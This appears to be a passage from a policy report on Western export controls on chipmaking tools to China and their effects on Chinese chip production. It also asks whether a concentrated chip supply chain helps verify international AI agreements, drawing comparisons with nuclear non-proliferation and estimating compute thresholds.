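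China missed the first of these lithography targets and seems unlikely to meet the second. Bernstein expected it to do better than planned in chip design and manufacturing, and possibly to fall short in equipment and materials. Export controls are only one reason for this difference, since chipmaking tools are also among the hardest things to copy. China came to dominate solar cells and became a leading maker of electric cars without any American controls to spur it on. In both industries, foreign firms helped train the suppliers that later competed with them.

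Research spending is a more direct test of whether the controls set off a boom in Chinese toolmaking. If they had, its growth should have accelerated. CSIS added up the research budgets of the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers and found that they grew very fast both before and after the controls, but somewhat more slowly since 2021. The figures leave out SMEE and Huawei's own toolmaking subsidiaries, which do not publish their research budgets and may have done much of the work that the controls prompted. Chinese fabs were also stockpiling foreign tools in those years, which temporarily reduced their need for Chinese ones.

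There is better evidence that controls changed what Chinese companies wanted to buy. In April 2018 the United States stopped its firms from selling chips to the telecoms company ZTE. Chinese leaders began to speak more urgently of self-reliance, and the central government told local officials to "do everything in their power" for the chip industry. YMTC began its campaign to remove American equipment in 2019. An executive at a Chinese chip designer told Nikkei that firms that once went to TSMC or Samsung by default had all turned to Chinese manufacturers.

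CSIS points out that wanting to replace foreign tools is not enough to do it. Since October 2022, Chinese toolmakers have lost legal access to American components and expert advice that they used to buy freely. The controls therefore give these firms customers but take away some of the help they need to serve them well. The added customers probably matter more for simpler tools that Chinese firms could already build, and the lost help probably matters more for lithography, which depends most on foreign parts.

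CSIS also argues that China has not advanced fastest in the fields that the United States controls most tightly. This comparison cannot show how fast China would have advanced in those fields without controls, because American officials chose to control the most difficult technologies, in which China would have advanced slowly anyway.

Relaxing the controls now would probably not reverse the trend. Observers quoted in the Global Times called the shift to Chinese chips irreversible whatever Washington does. The newspaper has a political interest in that message, but the Chinese government's conduct supports it, since it has kept H200s out even after the United States agreed to sell them. Allied governments can still affect how quickly Chinese toolmakers improve, but they have little chance of persuading Chinese fabs to depend on foreign tools again.

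### China without the controls

Huawei's history gives the clearest idea of how far the controls have set China back. Before 2020 it was one of TSMC's largest customers, and it was among the first to use TSMC's 5-nanometre process, alongside Apple. About five years later, SMIC was making Huawei's best phone processor on a process that fit fewer transistors per square millimetre than TSMC's 5-nanometre process. An efficiency core in a current Apple phone chip does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core and uses less than a quarter of the power.

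Without the controls, Huawei would probably have stayed with TSMC, and SMIC might have made fewer advanced chips than it does now. SMIC would have been able to buy EUV machines, since the Dutch government had licensed a sale to it before cancelling the licence in 2019. But it would have had to compete with TSMC for Chinese customers who now have no other supplier. The controls may therefore have increased demand for SMIC's advanced wafers while limiting their number and quality. This makes Chinese fab output a misleading measure of how the controls have affected China's supply of computing power.

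A rough calculation shows how large that loss could be. McGuire notes that Nvidia earned 20 to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls. If Chinese customers had received the same share of its computing output in 2026, they would have had the equivalent of 4.6 to 5.8 million H100s, five to seven times what Huawei is expected to make. The true loss could be smaller, because Chinese companies rent foreign chips abroad and smuggle others, and because their government might have limited imports anyway. It could also be larger, because without the controls Huawei would have been selling better chips made by TSMC.

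This calculation combines the effects of several controls, and the effect of the chipmaking tool controls alone is much harder to isolate. If the allies had refused to sell tools but kept selling chips and foundry services, as Khan proposed, China would have had plenty of computing power in 2026 but little capacity to produce its own. If they had sold tools freely and withheld only chips, SMIC might now have EUV machines, but it would still have needed years to learn to use them, and Huawei would still have been short of memory.

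The record also doesn't show what stricter controls could achieve. SemiAnalysis describes two fab buildings that form a continuous cleanroom, connected by a bridge that carries wafers. One building is on the Entity List and develops advanced chips, while the other can import tools that work for both mature and advanced production. The firm also estimated that Huawei's network of fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment. Chinese production lines in 2026 are full of American, Dutch and Japanese machines, most of which the manufacturers were legally allowed to sell.

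## Whether a concentrated supply chain helps to govern AI

Governments have two reasons to keep chipmaking tools out of China. One is to keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI. The other is to preserve governments' ability to slow or stop dangerous AI development, at home and abroad, if they decide to. Refusing a licence can serve both aims today, but the two aims lead to different policies on what to offer China later.

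### One policy with two aims

The national aim is more familiar in Washington. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the AI developer Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap with the United States. In a paper setting out two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in AI and that export controls protect their lead in computing power.

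In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), also argues for restraint, asking developers to improve AI capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Earlier in the year, Amodei had listed chip export controls among the policies that many safety advocates supported because they "preserve optionality", meaning that governments can still act later. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei also used the slowdown essay to ask Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking tools. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it stands to gain from such a ban whatever the ban's aim.

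The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that an early concern with anyone misusing advanced AI turned into a policy of slowing China. The shift was less clear-cut than that, since Khan and the NSCAI were already recommending controls on Chinese fabs in early 2021.

Both aims favour refusing chipmaking tools to a rival that accepts no outside inspection, because its fabs could supply secret data centres. A lead can also make restraint easier. If American developers are two years ahead, they can spend one of those years on safety work and still be in front. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that slowing down might shrink their lead less than it seems, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from.

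The aims conflict on several other decisions.

| Decision | To keep a lead over China | To keep restraint possible |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for Chinese fabs | Refuse as long as China is a rival | Refuse until China accepts verification |
| New fabs in allied countries | Build as many as demand supports | Build few, with chip tracking from the start |
| Chip sales to other countries | Sell widely, so that buyers do not turn to Huawei | Sell to large, monitored data centres and rent computing power to everyone else |
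| Research at American developers | Speed it up | Be able to slow it down |
| China's place in an agreement | Outside | Inside |

China's role in an agreement matters most for controls on chipmaking tools. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty meant to stop anyone from building AI capable of destroying humanity. The United States and China would be the first members of its executive council, and each could veto decisions. Only member countries could own AI chips, or the means of making them, that might lead to such AI if unsupervised. China could therefore keep advanced fabs if they were supervised. A policy of keeping China permanently behind would not allow this.

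### Counting chips where they are made

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks what could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they agreed that they should. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI. The paper assumes an agreement under which states ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and let one another verify compliance. The agreement fails if too many chips remain outside those data centres.

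Inspectors could keep track of new chips by counting them at the source. At present they would have to watch only a few fabs, packaging plants and memory makers, and could check their records against each other. Suppose that every AI processor needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory and that the memory makers ship eight million stacks to a packaging plant. If the plant reports 900,000 finished processors, it has to account for the other 800,000 stacks. If dozens of companies in many countries made these parts, inspectors would have far more records to check and could more easily miss a false one.

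Barnett therefore calls the concentrated supply chain a "governance asset". At a minimum, he says, governments should let chipmaking tools go only to countries likely to comply with a future verification regime. He considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold. He also thinks regaining control of production once it had spread would be difficult, though not impossible.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *How to Catch a GPU*. In the regime they describe, members would halt production at any fab that inspectors could not track, and would presumptively deny transfers of chipmaking tools to non-members. But of the eight proposals for international AI agreements they compared, six would track chip production and only two would control exports of fab equipment. One of those two, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap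 and colleagues, 2025), combines export controls with limits on how many chips fabs may make. Most of the proposals thus depend more on tracking chip production than on controlling who may equip a fab.

Barnett's minimum rule gives no clear answer for China. His plan depends on a US-China agreement, which requires China to accept verification. If China accepted, the rule would no longer require the allies to deny it tools. If China refused, stricter tool controls could limit its production but could not make the agreement work.

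The argument also depends on what "concentrated" means. Inspectors need production to take place at a few sites, whoever owns them, while allied governments can use access as leverage only if those sites depend on allied firms. If China built a complete supply chain of its own, the allies would lose most of their leverage, but inspectors might have only a few more large fabs to visit, if China let them in.

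### How far chips resemble uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer. Trusted companies might be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would check that chips were where their owners said and that old chips had been scrapped.

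The paper is often relevant to the debate on China, but its non-proliferation policy is aimed mainly at terrorists and small pariah states. For China, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence, in which each great power threatens to sabotage any rival AI project that seems likely to bring dominance or escape control. They also want the United States to make more AI chips at home, because a conflict over Taiwan could cut off the supply. Inspectors would then have more sites to watch, but the US government could order the companies there to cooperate.

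In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) suggests that chipmaking tools are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than like uranium itself, but calls the comparison imperfect. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich their own. Khan's plan to sell China chips for civilian purposes but not the tools to make them follows much the same logic.

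The comparison with nuclear technology fails because AI has no clear line between harmless and dangerous uses. A country that runs a power reactor still has to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium to build a bomb, and inspectors can look for those activities. But a data centre can train a dangerous model on the same chips it uses to train a harmless one, so a government that sells chips must also be able to check how the buyer uses them.

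The supply chain for AI chips is more concentrated than the one for nuclear goods, which makes chips easier to control in that respect. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. But Sastry and colleagues point out that border guards cannot detect chips the way they detect uranium, because chips are not radioactive.

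AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear non-proliferation regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. It argues that chips do not meet this condition, because buyers smuggle them and Chinese firms may eventually learn to make them. Chips are also ordinary commercial goods, and AI is useful across the economy, so restricting them holds back far more legitimate business than restricting plutonium does. Governments therefore face constant pressure to relax chip controls, as the US government did for the H200. There was also more agreement about the danger of nuclear weapons than there is about the danger of AI. Countries negotiated arms control after seeing what the weapons could do, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) observes,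 while some of the risks from AI are still speculative.

How quickly chips become outdated affects the two aims differently. Belfield argues that nobody can usefully stockpile the best chips, because companies must keep buying new ones to compete. This is true for a country trying to keep up with a rival. But an H100 will perform as many operations per second in 2030 as it did in 2023, and better algorithms will let it do more with them, so old chips can become more dangerous even as they become less competitive.

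A calculation based on the draft treaty shows how quickly this could happen. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second. If training uses 40% of that speed, an assumption, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the limit:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

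Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table shows how long the same 16 chips would take to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today.

| Years of further progress | At 3 times a year | At 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1 | 20 months | 1 month |
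| 2 | 7 months | 12 hours |

The higher rate may not last, and a small cluster might lack the memory to train some models. But even at the lower rate, a limit that is safe today would soon need tightening. Barnett concludes that governments would probably also have to restrict some AI research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Refusing China a scanner does not slow that research elsewhere.

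### How denial could make an agreement harder

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the American controls have worked reasonably well so far but could backfire. They seem to have made China invest more heavily in its own chip industry, and once that industry can supply leading-edge chips, the controls will no longer give the United States influence over Chinese AI, an outcome Ball considers inevitable. China began trying to supply its own chips long before the controls, so they have at most sped up that effort.

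A separate Chinese supply chain would matter for safety even if its chips were worse. The allies could require Nvidia to build location checks or usage meters into every chip it sells, including those bound for China, but they could not require this of Huawei. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, they would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. In Ansari's scenarios, the allies' hold on advanced chipmaking weakens between about 2032 and 2036, which leaves little or no time to spare.

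Denial may also leave negotiators with less influence, since the allies cannot threaten to withhold what they already refuse to sell. And Chinese officials may conclude that any agreement is meant to keep China behind, and so be less willing to admit inspectors to their fabs and data centres.

Other countries also have reason to object, because they would depend on the goodwill of the few states that decide who may have advanced chips and can perhaps switch them off remotely. Belfield expects large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent limits on their access. Corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse registries of chip owners, and the largest AI companies could gain from rules that limit smaller competitors' computing power. In response, Belfield proposes controlling only the most advanced AI chips, which make up less than 1% of chips finer than 7 nanometres.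 This works less well for chipmaking tools, since an immersion scanner can print ordinary chips as well as AI processors.

### Denial now, access later

Supporters of controls can reply that withholding chips lets the allies offer access in exchange for safe regulation of AI. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries could import large numbers of advanced chips if an international agency confirmed that they regulated AI safely. The allies would begin with a registry of chips, then add audits, then security features on the chips, and finally withhold chips from countries that did not join. China, which cannot buy the best chips under current rules, could regain access by meeting the agreement's conditions.

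Under a presumption of denial, officials could treat verified safeguards as a strong reason to approve a sale. The original MATCH Act would have required them to deny sales to the fabs it covered, even with such safeguards.

Offering China chips would be safer for the allies than offering it chipmaking tools. If China left the agreement, the allies could stop selling it chips, and its existing stock would fall behind within a few years. But China would keep any lithography scanners it had bought, which can run for decades, and the allies could only stop servicing them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that shared export controls are hard to protect against a country that later decides to break the agreement.

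China may not want the chips that the allies would prefer to offer. Its government has kept H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which suggests that it values self-reliance more than access to some foreign chips. It might ask for chipmaking tools instead. It would also have reason to doubt an American promise, given how often US policy has changed. Belfield expects the necessary institutions to take years or decades to build, and the allies' lead in chipmaking tools may not last that long.

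The two governments have at least begun to talk about AI. Ahead of a dialogue planned for September 2026, the Center for American Progress wrote that nobody should expect a treaty, but that the two sides should discuss losing control of AI and moderating the speed of its development. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the United States to use the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. This preparation would be useful under either view of tool controls, because access can't be traded for verification until there is a way to verify.

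### What tool controls cannot reach

Controls on chipmaking tools affect future production, but millions of AI chips are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

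Controls on chipmaking tools also do not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia, or from training its models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic urged tighter export controls because Chinese rivals were using unauthorised distillation to catch up. Limits on chips could make distillation slower or more expensive, but developers would have to prevent it mainly by controlling who can use their models.

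Most AI chips are in American data centres, where a licensing policy for sales to China has no effect on what developers do. An American company could train a dangerous model on legally purchased chips, and a customer could misuse it. Ball points out that denying computing power to the domestic economy would make no sense, and warns that monitoring chips in the United States could create security vulnerabilities or let the government spy on users. Barnett nevertheless wants governments to support research on chip monitoring. He also recommends that they protect employees who raise concerns and require developers to report AI capabilities, incidents and chip stockpiles.

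Such domestic measures would have to work before a dangerous model existed. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, but only a few are needed to run it afterward. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.
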